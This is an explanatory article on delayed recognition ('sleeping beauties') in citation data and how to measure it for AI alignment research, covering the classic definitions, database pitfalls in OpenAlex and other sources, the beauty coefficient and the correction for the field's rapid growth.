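# Delayed recognition and citation trajectories of alignment research

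## What delayed recognition is and why it matters for alignment research

Delayed recognition is the pattern in which a scientific work gets little attention for years after it appears and much more later. Researchers in scientometrics, the quantitative study of scientific literature, look for this pattern in citations, and they call a paper with a strongly delayed rise a sleeping beauty. The usual example is Gregor Mendel's 1865 paper on plant hybrids, whose importance other scientists took about thirty-four years to recognize. For AI alignment, the practical question is whether citation records would show it if researchers noticed valuable work late. This matters to anyone who uses early citations to decide what to read, fund or build on, because those citations don't distinguish papers that will be recognized late from papers that will never be useful.

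Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and much of it is never published in a journal. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an early survey of the literature, gathered 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss technical ideas, along with blogs and reports. Authors still cite work across these formats. For example, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites preprints, forum posts from 2019 and 2020, a researcher's short note on the Alignment Forum, and a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum. Meanwhile, the number of conference papers has grown. At the conferences it covered, *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 papers on AI safety, a somewhat wider category than alignment, in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

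A citation is an entry in a later work's reference list, and a work's citation trajectory is the number of citations it receives in each year after it appears. The study of delayed recognition relies almost entirely on the shape of that trajectory. A citation shows that a later author thought the work worth listing, but not whether the author was building on it, attacking it or filling out an introduction. A researcher who changes plans because of a post but never writes a paper adds nothing to its citation count. Databases also count only the citing works they cover, so an alignment post that people argued over for years in forum comments could still have a flat trajectory.

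### Garfield's idea and van Raan's definition

The idea of measuring neglect this way goes back to Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, then the only citation database. In a 1980 essay in his magazine *Current Contents*, "Premature Discovery or Delayed Recognition—Why?", he suggested that his institute might develop an algorithm to pick out cases from citation histories. He was still collecting examples by post in 1989, when he published four candidates sent in by readers in *More Delayed Recognition. Part 1*.

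In *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2*, Garfield (1990) set a numerical test for delayed recognition. A paper qualified if it received ten or fewer citations a year at age ten and at least ten times as many at age twenty. About 20 of the 750 most-cited papers in the index passed. One was Raymond Ahlquist's 1948 paper on adrenotropic receptors, which averaged 8 citations a year until 1958 and reached 134 in 1967. Eight citations a year is respectable for most papers, so the test includes papers that were modestly known before they became famous, as well as papers that nobody noticed.

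*Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) gave delayed recognition its popular name and a stricter definition with three dimensions. Length of sleep is the number of years a paper is neglected, and van Raan searched for periods of five to ten years. Depth of sleep is the average number of citations a year in that period. An average of at most one counts as deep sleep, and between one and two as less deep. Intensity of awakening is the number of citations in the next four years, and the lowest class he counted was 21 to 30 citations. He excluded self-citations throughout.

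The search covered about 20 million articles. Among the roughly one million from 1988, 48 had a deep sleep of ten years and then at least 21 citations in the next four, and another 311 did the same from a less deep sleep. Van Raan summarised all his counts in one formula,

$$N \propto s^{-2.7}\; c_s^{\,2.5}\; c_w^{-6.6}$$

where *N* is the number of sleeping beauties, *s* the length of sleep in years, *c_s* the citations received during it and *c_w* the citations received in the four years after. The last exponent is the striking one. With the other terms held fixed, doubling the length of sleep cuts the number of cases by a factor of about 6.5, while doubling the citations on awakening cuts it almost a hundredfold. The most extreme case he found was Larry Romans's 1986 paper on supergravity, which had no citations for ten years and then 64 in four. Van Raan's word for the later paper whose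 citation ends the neglect is the prince, and here it was a 1995 paper by Joseph Polchinski.

Garfield's 1980 essay is a good test of both definitions, because for decades hardly anyone but Garfield cited it. To reconstruct its citation trajectory in *Forsaking your own*, Mir and Ausloos (2025) had to combine three databases. Scopus listed 45 citing papers, Web of Science 93 and Google Scholar 205, which came to 214 distinct papers, and Mir and Ausloos added 20 self-citations by Garfield. Garfield also discussed delayed recognition in several other essays without listing the 1980 piece as a reference, and by standard practice those don't count as citations.

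Excluding self-citations, Garfield's essay collected 10 citations in its first 25 years and never more than one in any year up to 2002. After van Raan's paper appeared, citations to the essay rose to 4 in 2005, totaled 20 from 2007 to 2010, and peaked at 19 in both 2018 and 2023. About three quarters of the papers that cited the essay after 2004 also cited van Raan, who had not cited it himself. Van Raan's paper had 14 citations by its second year. Mir and Ausloos think the vivid name helped, which is plausible, but a comparison of two papers can't establish it.

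They call the essay a clear case of a sleeping beauty, with a "feeble awakening". Strictly, it narrowly misses the 2004 definition, because the lowest awakening class starts at 21 citations in four years and the essay had 20. It also fails Garfield's test. Mir and Ausloos read that test as allowing at most ten citations over the whole first decade, and the essay had 21 by 1990, of which 16 were Garfield's own. Garfield's restated version used yearly counts, but the essay fails that version too, with at least four citations in 1990 and at most one in 2000. Evidently, a paper that is barely cited for a quarter of a century and then visibly revives may or may not qualify as a case of delayed recognition.

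### The dispute over rarity

By 2004 Garfield had come to doubt that delayed recognition mattered much. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) searched the 450,000 research and review articles in the 1980 edition of the Science Citation Index for papers that had few citations for five years but became highly cited over the following 15. They counted a paper as highly cited if it had at least 50 citations or ten times the average for its journal. They found 60 papers with delayed recognition, or 1.3 in 10,000, and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

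The printed definition does not quite match the count, which comes from *Better Late Than Never?*, published a year earlier by Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs. They ran the search four ways. When they required at least 100 later citations, they found 77 papers with at most one citation in the first three years and 29 with at most two in the first five. Because 100 citations was about average in some journals, they changed the requirement to at least 50 citations and ten times the journal's average. They then found 60 papers using the three-year period and 16 using the five-year period. The later article describes five years of neglect but reports the three-year count. Using the five-year count lowers the share to about 0.4 in 10,000.

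That makes delayed recognition look rarer still, as does another result from the same study. Only 0.3% of the papers with no citations through 1984 had passed 15 citations by 2000, compared with 25% of all papers. Late first citations were much more common. Glänzel and Garfield wrote that a paper uncited for three to five years has little chance of ever being cited, but the totals in the 2003 study (60% of papers cited within three years, 78.5% within 21) imply that nearly half of those still uncited after three years were eventually cited. Large late successes almost never happened. Van Raan bluntly told the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that most unnoticed articles stay unnoticed because they are not interesting.

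In mathematics, however, only about 60% of papers that were ever cited received their first citation within three years, compared with more than 80% in biomedical research. Glänzel and colleagues advise waiting longer than three years before judging theoretical work, and this may well apply to the alignment research that is close to mathematics.

Van Raan estimated that about a million papers a year include 100 to 1,000 less prominent cases, or 0.01% to 0.1%, which is of the same order as Glänzel and Garfield's estimate. *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (Aghayeva) gives the lower figure, about 0.01%, and calls the thresholds behind it somewhat arbitrary. This agreement is less reassuring because the count depends on the thresholds, which *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) varied for physics papers published from 1980 onwards. The table gives the number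 of these papers that averaged at least five citations a year in the two years after their neglect ended.

| Highest average citations a year during the sleep | Five-year sleep | Ten-year sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 664 | 182 |
| 1.0 | 3,994 | 871 |

The number of sleeping beauties rises from 3 under the strictest setting to 3,994 under the loosest. A little of that difference arises because fewer publication years leave room for a ten-year sleep, but most of it comes from the thresholds. Requiring ten citations a year on awakening instead of five cuts the count from 871 to 20. Any percentage given for how common sleeping beauties are therefore reflects the chosen cut-offs as much as it reflects science, and Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, found no natural dividing line for setting those cut-offs.

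A paper can seem to have delayed recognition only because of the database used to count its citations. One of the 60 papers from 1980, on statistical models for psychologists, had only one citation in the Science Citation Index by 1982. But psychologists had noticed it at once. In the companion index for the social sciences, its citations were frequent from 1981 and exceeded 2,000 by 2000. An alignment paper could likewise look neglected in a standard index if its first readers cited it in forum posts.

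### What exists for alignment research

No published study appears to compute delayed recognition across a body of alignment research. The evidence has to come from studies of science in general and from partial data on alignment collected for other purposes.

The general rates are hard to apply to alignment research. At van Raan's rates of 0.01% to 0.1%, the 2,845 preprints and forum posts in *Researching Alignment Research* would include between zero and three sleeping beauties, so a search with strict thresholds could find none even if alignment researchers were no quicker than other researchers to notice good work. Most of the literature is also too young for the classic tests. Garfield's test requires twenty years of citations, and a paper from 2020 has only about six years of them.

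Growth in a field can also make recognition look delayed, because an older paper has more reference lists in which to appear. Citations to a 1932 paper on the hormone inhibin, one of the cases in Garfield's 1990 essay, took off in the mid-1970s, at about the time that papers on inhibin became more numerous. The yearly number of safety papers in *Whose Safety?* rose 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, so citations to an older alignment paper can rise late without anyone having changed their mind about it.

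*What holds AI safety together*, a study by social science PhD students, maps co-authorship across 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, chosen to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. The students seriously considered using citations as well, but decided against it because they couldn't find a convincing way to weight citations by time in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints, and because citations are harder to interpret than co-authorship. Both are real obstacles, though scientometricians have worked on the first for decades.

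Other collections have some of the data needed to study delayed recognition. Riedel and Deibel built a public bibliographic database of research on the safety of transformative AI, which is a starting point for deciding which papers to include. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* identifies the most-cited tenth of AI safety articles from each publication year, and reports that 44% of them had authors at American organisations. It uses citation totals at a single date, which can be the same for a paper that was cited often from the start and one that was rarely cited for its first five years.

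## Choosing the papers and collecting dated citations

Anyone studying delayed recognition in alignment research has to build the citation trajectories first, because the existing collections hold only citation totals or no citations at all. Researchers should write the rules for which works count before looking at any citation figures, because otherwise they will find it hard not to bend the rules towards papers they have heard of. They should then list every work from the chosen years that meets the rules, date each one by its first public appearance, and merge its versions before collecting citations year by year.

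### Why the list can't start from famous papers

It is tempting to take the papers that alignment researchers now call foundational and check how long each one took to catch on. This can produce good case histories, but it can't show how much good work the field missed, because the missed work isn't on the list. Suppose that, of all the valuable papers from some year, researchers recognized *E* early, *L* late and *M* never. A list of foundational papers gives the first of these shares, while the question is about the second:

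$$\frac{L}{E+L} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{L+M}{E+L+M}$$

With 60 papers recognized early and 10 recognized late, the list suggests that 14% of valuable work was recognized late. If the field also missed 5 valuable papers, the true share recognized late or never is 20%. If it missed 130, the share is 70%. The list is the same in both cases because it includes only papers that were eventually recognized. This is selection by outcome, since recognition is also what the study is trying to measure.

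Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, gathered 15,197 papers in eight clusters of publications linked by citations, and called a few of the most-cited papers in each area "foundational". For robustness, these were two papers, from 2014 and 2015, on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. The 2015 paper had more than 6,000 citations. Highly cited papers are a sensible introduction for newcomers, but they would be a useless sample for measuring neglect. The full clusters would be a better starting point, although they include some papers that aren't about safety. It's also important to save the list of papers itself, because the map of science from which Toner and Acharya drew the clusters went through a major update before their brief came out, and the clusters no longer exist in their original form.

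*Citation analysis of computer systems papers* (Frachtenberg, 2023) offers a better model from a neighbouring field. It followed 2,088 papers from 50 conferences held in 2017, whether or not anyone cited them. After five years the median paper had 23 citations, seven had more than 1,000, and 1.5% had none. Nobody could have calculated the uncited share from a list of well-known papers. Identifying which ignored papers were good still takes a separate judgement of importance, but a whole cohort at least includes them.

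The search method can also lead to selection by outcome. Working backwards through the reference lists of review articles finds only works that have already been cited. Working forwards avoids this, for example by collecting every later paper that cites at least three works on a starting list, since some of those papers will have no citations of their own. This still misses papers that cite nothing on the starting list, which may include some of the most original work.

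### Two alignment collections

To be included in Riedel and Deibel's database, first released in 2020, a paper must be directly motivated by the safety of transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did) and must contribute substantially to it. They excluded papers that would probably have been written without that motive. They aimed for near-complete coverage of about 360 papers, books and reports that 17 organizations with some safety focus produced from 2016 to 2020, and added about 570 other items less systematically. Nearly every item that could have a Google Scholar citation total has one, but their tool did not collect the dates of those citations.

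The entries taken from organizations' own publication lists are the most useful for a study of delay, because an organization usually lists its ignored papers along with its famous ones. The blog posts are less useful because Riedel and Deibel included a post only if it had reached some level of notability in the community, which again selects by outcome.

In the comments on the release, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt objected that the database favoured large organizations such as DeepMind. It included AugMix, a paper on making image classifiers more robust, but left out another robustness paper with the same first author and publication year and four times the citations. Steinhardt said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organizations, especially small ones, because they tended to answer emails.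 Riedel agreed that this was unfair to unaffiliated researchers, but had no easy way to track them. The papers Steinhardt had named were added to the database, though Riedel expected to remove them at the next review because they were too concerned with near-term problems, and would have dropped most of the comparable DeepMind papers too.

Steinhardt's other argument, which matters more for measuring delay, concerned verification, or proving that a neural network behaves correctly over a whole range of inputs. Steinhardt thought that if a small group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, had worked on verification and got little attention, its papers would have met the criteria. Instead, two early papers had drawn many other researchers into the topic, so it now looked like ordinary machine learning. If that's right, a rule about motivation will tend to exclude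 early successes and keep failures, and the field will look slower to notice good work than it was. Riedel answered that the hypothetical papers shouldn't have qualified either. Steinhardt suggested including early work that had led to an important line of research, and Riedel agreed that an ideal database would do something like this. That would improve a reading list, but it would bias a study of delay by selecting papers for their later influence.

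The safest rule for choosing papers is one that a reader could have applied on the day a paper came out, using only its text. Two people can apply it separately with the citation counts hidden, and then settle their disagreements. Any boundary will be arguable, so the analysis is also worth running once with a narrow rule and once with a broad one.

In *Understanding AI alignment research* (also titled *Researching Alignment Research*), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) selected documents mainly by source. They downloaded posts from the Alignment Forum and found arXiv papers by extending a 2020 collection by hand. The number of arXiv papers in their collection fell sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing, so they suspected they were missing recent papers and trained a classifier to find more.

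The classifier learned to separate the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers they cite, using a numerical summary of each paper's title and abstract. Kirchner and colleagues trained it on 80% of the papers and tested it on the rest, where its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.75. This means it scores a randomly chosen alignment paper higher than a randomly chosen other paper about 75% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

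The share of a classifier's selected papers that are about alignment depends on the cut-off score and on how rare alignment papers are, as well as on the AUC, so an AUC of 0.75 does not mean that 75% of the selected papers are about alignment. If 50 of 1,000 papers are about alignment, and the cut-off accepts half of those 50 and a tenth of the other 950, only 25 of the 120 accepted papers are about alignment, yet the classifier could easily have an AUC of about 0.75. Kirchner and colleagues applied their classifier to arXiv's artificial intelligence section and added 4,621 papers, over six times as many as they had started with. The true share among those may well be higher than in this example, because the papers in the test were unusually hard to tell apart, but a study of delay should have people read the candidates before counting them.

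The Kirchner collection is useful here because neither the classifier nor the forum download depended on citation counts, so it could include papers that nobody cited. But the classifier was trained on papers that somebody had already thought worth collecting. It will probably do worst on papers that describe an alignment problem in unfamiliar words, and those may be the most likely to go unnoticed. The collection also consists of texts, so the citations have to come from another source.

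### Dating works and merging their versions

"Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, was publicly available by 2017 at the latest, but the journal version came out in 2020. Dating the paper to 2020 leaves out at least three years in which people could read and cite it. If its citations had taken off in 2022, for example, the delay would appear to be two years instead of five or more. A program that starts each trajectory in the recorded publication year would also discard any citations from 2017 to 2019.

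Riedel and Deibel noted that they dated preprints by first appearance but published articles by publication date, so a paper could move from one year to another when a journal accepted it. Fixing this would have meant looking up the first appearance of every published article by hand. A study of delay has to do this work, though arXiv makes it easier by showing each paper's first submission date.

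Dates in the large databases need the same care. OpenAlex is a free index of scholarly works that researchers can download in bulk. Its reference page for records, *Attributes*, explains that the publication date belongs to the main version of a work and that other versions may be earlier. Many of OpenAlex's records come from Crossref, where most academic publishers register their articles. In *Publications on Jan 1*, Crossref's Martyn Rittman explains that 1 January can be the default publication date. A paper from December could therefore look eleven months older than it is, which matters if the study measures delay in months.

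Publication dates in OpenAlex are sometimes wrong by years. Srivatsa (2025), in *Older works referencing newer works*, noticed that a paper from 2020 seemed to cite one from 2025. The cited paper was "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Other OpenAlex users traced the error to a Chinese preprint server that had registered copies of the paper under new identifiers, with the upload date as the publication date. OpenAlex had found fewer than 7,000 citations to the paper, against more than 200,000 in Google Scholar. In the same discussion, Gabor Schubert of Stockholm University pointed out that the original conference paper has no DOI, the standard identifier for scholarly documents. He suggested automatically checking for works with many citations from before their own publication date. This check is easy to run on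 alignment papers, many of which also came out at conferences that don't issue DOIs.

An alignment paper may exist as a forum post, a preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper, and different authors will cite different versions. Donner says in *Open, but Uncounted* that the big commercial citation indexes don't regularly count citations to the preprint of an article that later appears in a journal. Early citations are the most likely to go to the preprint, so leaving them out makes a work look more neglected in its first years than it was. OpenAlex tries to keep the versions of a work in one record, but it doesn't always succeed. Summers (2024), in *Record location linking*, gives an example in which it joined an arXiv preprint to the published article. An answer in *Help*, another discussion among OpenAlex users, describes the handling of citations to different preprint versions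 as a known challenge.

To merge versions by hand, list all the identifiers and titles of a work, find everything that cites any of them, and count each citing work once. For year *t* the count is

$$c_t = \Bigl|\bigcup_{v} A_{v,t}\Bigr|$$

where $A_{v,t}$ is the set of works from year *t* that cite version *v*. If 12 works cite the preprint in some year, 9 cite the journal version and 3 of these cite both, the count is 18. The citing works need merging too, or a paper that cites the work in both its preprint and its published form will count twice. Titles alone aren't enough for matching. The Kirchner study has two, and a search for one of them would miss citations to the other.

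Deciding whether a forum post is a version of a paper or a separate work takes judgement. A reasonable rule is to merge them when both have the same authors and main result, and to keep them separate when the post contains only an early form of the idea. The inclusion rules should state this criterion, because dating a paper by a loosely related post could add years to its apparent delay.

### Getting citations by year

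Google Scholar is the broadest of the three obvious free sources of citations. Semantic Scholar, a search engine run by the Allen Institute for AI, can look up a paper by its arXiv number and often shows the sentence in which another paper cites it.

| Source | Dates of citations | Preprints | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Shows totals; a user can limit the citing works to one year at a time | Usually groups them with the published version | Very broad, including theses and reports, but limits automated collection |
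| OpenAlex | Gives ready-made counts for about ten years, or a full list of dated citing works | Joins some to the published version and misses many from arXiv | Broad, with gaps in reference lists |
| Semantic Scholar | Gives a list of dated citing works | Usually joins them to the published version | Strong in computer science |

OpenAlex's ready-made yearly counts are convenient but misleading for this kind of study. They cover only the last ten years, so in December 2026 the counts for a paper from 2014 start at about 2017, omitting the early years that matter most for studying a neglected paper. The counts also leave out years with no citations. Suppose a paper from 2017 got 1 citation in 2018, 2 in 2022, 9 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. The list will contain four entries, and a program that treats them as consecutive years will show steady growth instead of a long period of neglect. According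 to OpenAlex's *Common attributes*, the order of the years also varies between types of record, so the user has to sort them first.

The counts can also be wrong. Dumlao (2025), in *Total works and cites don't match sums in counts by year*, found that the yearly figures for many authors added up to far more than their totals. In a case supplied by another user, the yearly counts added up to 1,467 citations, while the website showed 958. Schubert rebuilt that author's figures from the individual citing works. The two sets were almost identical up to 2018 but diverged after that, and for 2024 the ready-made count was 328 and the rebuilt one 177. Counts for single papers may not have the same fault as these author counts, but an error that inflates only the recent years looks like late recognition.

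Schubert's method is the best choice. To apply it, a researcher retrieves from OpenAlex every work that cites a given paper, groups the results by publication year, and adds a zero for each year since the paper first appeared that has no citations. OpenAlex's official examples include a query of this kind. Downloading the citing works themselves is better still, because the researcher can then remove self-citations, merge duplicates and correct wrong dates. By default, searches leave out about 190 million lower-quality records, mostly datasets and works found in a single repository. The researcher can include them, but has to make the same choice for every paper.

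Even a rebuilt count includes only the citations that the database has found. OpenAlex's *Citations* explains that the service matches references by DOI where possible, otherwise tries details such as the title, and drops any reference to a work it has no record of. Miura (2025) estimated that about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers were missing from OpenAlex, although its coverage of most other preprint servers was above 98%. If an alignment preprint is missing, OpenAlex has no citation trajectory for it and doesn't count its citations to other papers.

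Whole reference lists are often missing too. According to *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* (2026), 57% of articles from the Global South that were below the median in both prestige and journal impact had no references in OpenAlex. Work first cited by researchers at less prestigious institutions could therefore look more neglected than it was.

OpenAlex also publishes a field-weighted citation impact score, which compares a work's citations with the average for similar works. This score is unsuitable for finding delayed recognition because it counts only citations from the publication year and the three years after it. A paper that is rarely cited for five years and then becomes widely cited will keep its low score.

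How much these gaps matter depends on the question. Frachtenberg compared Google Scholar with Scopus, a commercial index, and found that Google Scholar's counts were higher but almost perfectly correlated with Scopus's, so the choice of database may make little difference when ranking conference papers. That result is less reassuring for alignment, where much of the citing happens in preprints and posts. A correlation between totals also doesn't show that the counts for a paper's early years are accurate. A practical compromise is to take dated citing works from OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar and check a sample of papers by hand in Google Scholar. The sample should include plenty of papers with few citations, because two missing citations can make a modestly cited paper look ignored.

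### Links between posts, and references from papers

Citation databases omit most forum posts, so these need a different method. The Alignment Forum automatically records each link from one post to another as a pingback, and lists the linking posts under "Mentioned in". Pingbacks give a citation trajectory if each linking post is counted only once, posts by the same author are excluded, and the rest are grouped by year of publication. Newsletters and link roundups routinely mention many posts, so they are best counted separately.

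Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, a larger discussion site that runs on the same software. Each post has two web addresses, so it's safer to match posts by the identifier that both addresses contain. Authors can also edit old posts, so a link in a 2018 post may have been added in 2023, which would make its target seem to have received attention earlier than it did. A post that links to something newer than itself has probably been edited, but most edits can't be detected this way.

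To find which forum posts papers cite, researchers have to choose a set of papers, download their full texts, and search the reference lists for forum addresses and then for post titles, since some authors leave out the address. This search would find the forum posts that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites. The results depend on which papers are in the set, so researchers need to explain how they chose them and use the same set for every post.

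It's best to report pingbacks and references from papers separately. If a post gets 10 pingbacks a year for three years and 2 a year after that, while references from papers go from none to 8 a year, the total is 10 every year and hides the fact that academic authors picked up the post three years after forum writers did. There's also no obvious way to weight one count against the other, since adding a link takes a few seconds, while a reference in a paper usually has to get past co-authors and sometimes reviewers. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tends to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv, so a combined count would partly reflect the kind of research a post belongs to.

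### When only totals are available

If yearly counts are unavailable, two totals from different dates can still provide evidence of a late rise. Suppose a paper from the start of 2017 had 6 citations at the end of 2020 and 126 at the end of 2026. It averaged 1.5 citations a year in the first period and 20 a year in the second, and it can't have had more than 6 in any of its first four years, which is good evidence that it rose late. But the totals would be the same whether it gained 20 citations every year from 2021, or 10 a year until 2025 and then 70 in 2026, so they aren't enough to determine the awakening year or the height of the peak. More snapshots reduce this uncertainty. Frachtenberg recorded Google Scholar totals every month for a year, every three months in the second year and every six months after that, which comes close to a real trajectory.

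The difference between two totals also includes changes in the database. In *Questions on snapshot variance and ID drops*, an OpenAlex user compared one institution's 2024 publications as they stood in November 2025 and in May 2026. The number of publications had risen from 7,951 to 9,492, even though 2024 was long over, and their citations had risen from 305,670 to 377,643. The user lists a gain of 87,398 citation links and a loss of 15,425 works, but the loss was presumably also in citations, since the two figures differ by exactly the change in citations. OpenAlex had also just rebuilt its whole system and added 190 million works, so totals from before and after the rebuild aren't really comparable. One safeguard is to look up every paper in the cohort on the same two dates, since a change in coverage should raise many papers' totals at once.

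Riedel and Deibel's database of alignment research includes Google Scholar citation totals from around the end of 2020. Looking up the same 360 or so items again today would show which papers with few citations then have gained many since. This would take perhaps a few days.

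## Computing how late a paper was recognised, and correcting for field growth

The usual way to measure a paper's delay from its year-by-year citation trajectory is the beauty coefficient, *B*, which Ke and colleagues introduced in 2015. *B* increases with the length of a paper's neglect and the height of its later citation peak, and it needs no cut-off for either. Researchers still use it to measure delayed recognition, as in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025). For alignment research, though, *B* is badly misleading when computed from raw citation counts, because the field has grown so fast.

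### The beauty coefficient and the awakening year

Let $c_t$ be the number of citations a paper receives at age $t$, where age 0 is the year it appeared. Let $t_m$ be the age at which its yearly citations peak, so that $c_{t_m}$ is the height of the peak. Now draw a straight line from the first year's citations to the peak. The height of this line at age $t$ is

$$\ell_t = c_0 + \frac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t$$

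*B* adds up how far the paper fell below the line each year, relative to the citations it did receive:

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max\{1,\,c_t\}}$$

The denominator is the year's citations, or 1 if there were none, to avoid dividing by zero. Years after the peak don't count towards *B*. A paper has a *B* of zero if it peaks in its first year or if its citations rise in a straight line. If they rise quickly and then level off towards the peak, *B* is negative.

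The awakening year is the year, up to the peak, in which the paper's citations are farthest from the line. Ke and colleagues measure this distance at right angles to the line, but for any one paper it is a fixed multiple of the vertical gap, so the year with the largest vertical gap is the same year. The formula also gives an awakening year for papers with a *B* near or below zero, but that year means little.

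Suppose a paper receives 0, 2, 4, 10, 40 and 100 citations in its first six years. A straight line from the first year's count to the sixth year's goes from 0 to 100 in five steps, so it rises by 20 citations a year.

| Age | Citations | Line | Gap | Gap divided by citations (or by 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 36 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 60 | 50 | 5 |
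| 4 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 1 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to *B* = 24. The largest gap is 50, at age 3, so the awakening comes just before the jump from 10 citations to 40. Ages 1 and 2 contribute three quarters of the total despite their smaller gaps, because the paper had so few citations in those years.

*B* depends heavily on a paper's age at its citation peak. A paper with no citations until its peak year has a *B* of $c_{t_m}(t_m-1)/2$. For a peak of 100 citations, *B* is 200 if the peak comes at age 5 and 2,450 if it comes at age 50. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on a paradox in quantum mechanics has a *B* of 2,258. An alignment paper from 2019 that had no citations until 2025 would need about 900 that year to match it. Comparing an alignment paper's *B* with those of the famous cases, or even with that of an alignment paper several years older, therefore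 makes little sense.

### Extreme cases and chance

Ke and colleagues computed *B* for 384,649 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society and for 22,379,244 papers across the natural and social sciences. Both sets exclude papers with no citations, which make up over a third of the larger database. The highest value was 11,600, for a 1906 chemistry paper on adsorption whose awakening year was 2002. About 224,000 papers had a *B* of at least 33, and 1,000 had at least 318, with the number of papers falling smoothly as *B* rises between these levels.

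Researchers can compute *B* without a threshold, but they still need one to decide which papers to list as sleeping beauties. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) notes this and treats the freedom to choose a threshold as a strength, because different studies need different ones. That seems right as long as researchers publish the whole distribution along with their list.

Ke and colleagues also tested whether simple processes could produce such high values. In the physics data, they repeatedly picked two citations at random and swapped the papers they pointed to, unless the swap would have made a paper cite a later one. Each paper kept its total number of citations and the length of its reference list, but the timing of its citations became random. The highest *B* in the reshuffled data was 30, whereas one 1951 paper had a *B* of 1,722 in the real data.

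Their other test used preferential attachment, in which papers attract new citations in proportion to the ones they already have. They rebuilt the physics literature year by year, keeping the real numbers of papers and references but assigning each reference by this rule. They counted every paper as having one extra citation so that uncited papers could also be cited. *B* again had a much smaller range than in the real data. Under preferential attachment, papers that get ahead early tend to stay ahead, so a late rise is difficult.

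Other random models do allow late rises. In *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, Burrell (2005) used an established statistical model of citation and found that moderate cases might well occur by chance, but could not show the same for papers that lie dormant for a long time and then become extremely popular. Burrell suggested that the model, built for small, uniform sets of papers, might not suit the whole of science, or that the extreme papers might really have been ahead of their time.

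In Simkin and Roychowdhury's *A mathematical theory of citing*, imaginary authors cite a few random papers from the previous year and copy the rest of their references from that year's reference lists. A paper's citations next year then depend on how many it has this year, so a few lucky citations can lead to more. One simulated paper got few citations for about ten years and then more and more, although nobody in the simulation had discovered anything about it. Chance can therefore produce a late rise in citations, but the model can't explain every case. Because authors copy only from the previous year's lists, a paper that goes a full year without a citation can never recover, as Larry Romans's supergravity paper did after ten uncited years.

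Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Stochastic dynamic model of a growing network based on self-exciting point process*, fitted a more realistic model to 40,195 physics papers from 1984. In their model, a paper's expected citations are a weighted average of two quantities. One depends on its total so far and fades with age, and the other is simply last year's count. For a paper with *k* citations so far, the weight on last year's count is about

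$$\frac{k+3}{k+60}$$

They say this accounts for sleeping beauties, since a recent burst of citations can now lead to more citations even if a paper's total is small. Their simulations closely matched the spread of citation totals among the real papers, but that doesn't test whether the model produces the right number of late rises. The weight is also only 14% for a paper with 6 citations, compared with 78% for one with 200, which suggests the mechanism is better at sustaining a rise than at starting one.

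On this evidence, luck probably doesn't explain the most extreme sleeping beauties, but it could explain milder cases. Nearly all alignment papers are too young to be extreme cases, so luck could explain their delayed recognition. Repeating the reshuffling test on alignment citations would help check this. If a paper's real *B* is higher than almost all its values in a thousand reshuffled versions of the data, random timing is unlikely to be the reason.

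### Correcting for the growth of the field

Suppose the literature that could cite the invented paper doubles every year, with sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Dividing each year's citations by the size of the literature gives field-normalised citations of 0, 1, 1, 1.25, 2.5 and 3.125. The new line rises by 0.625 a year, and the terms for ages 1 to 4 are −0.375, 0.25, 0.5 and 0. Their sum, *B*, is 0.375, down from 24, so nearly all of the apparent delay was due to field growth. The paper's field-normalised citations still roughly tripled between ages 1 and 5, but *B* is close to zero when the rise is roughly steady.

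In most of science this correction is small over a few years. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) reports that the total number of citations across the Web of Science grows by 5.1% a year, doubling every 13.6 years. AI safety has grown much faster. The Emerging Technology Observatory, using a very broad definition of the field, estimated that the yearly number of articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, or about 33% a year.

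Growth at the main machine learning conferences has been faster still. The 2026 post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three of them (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) since 2019 by title and abstract, and counted 2,328 as AI safety papers. The number rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025, slightly more than doubling each year on average. The 2026 count was already 999 without NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year.

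The *B* of the invented paper varies enormously with the growth rate used to correct it:

| Assumed yearly growth of the citing literature | *B* of the invented paper |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| 5.1%, as for citations in all of science | 20 |
| 33%, as for AI safety broadly defined | 8.4 |
| 100%, close to the rate for conference papers | 0.375 |

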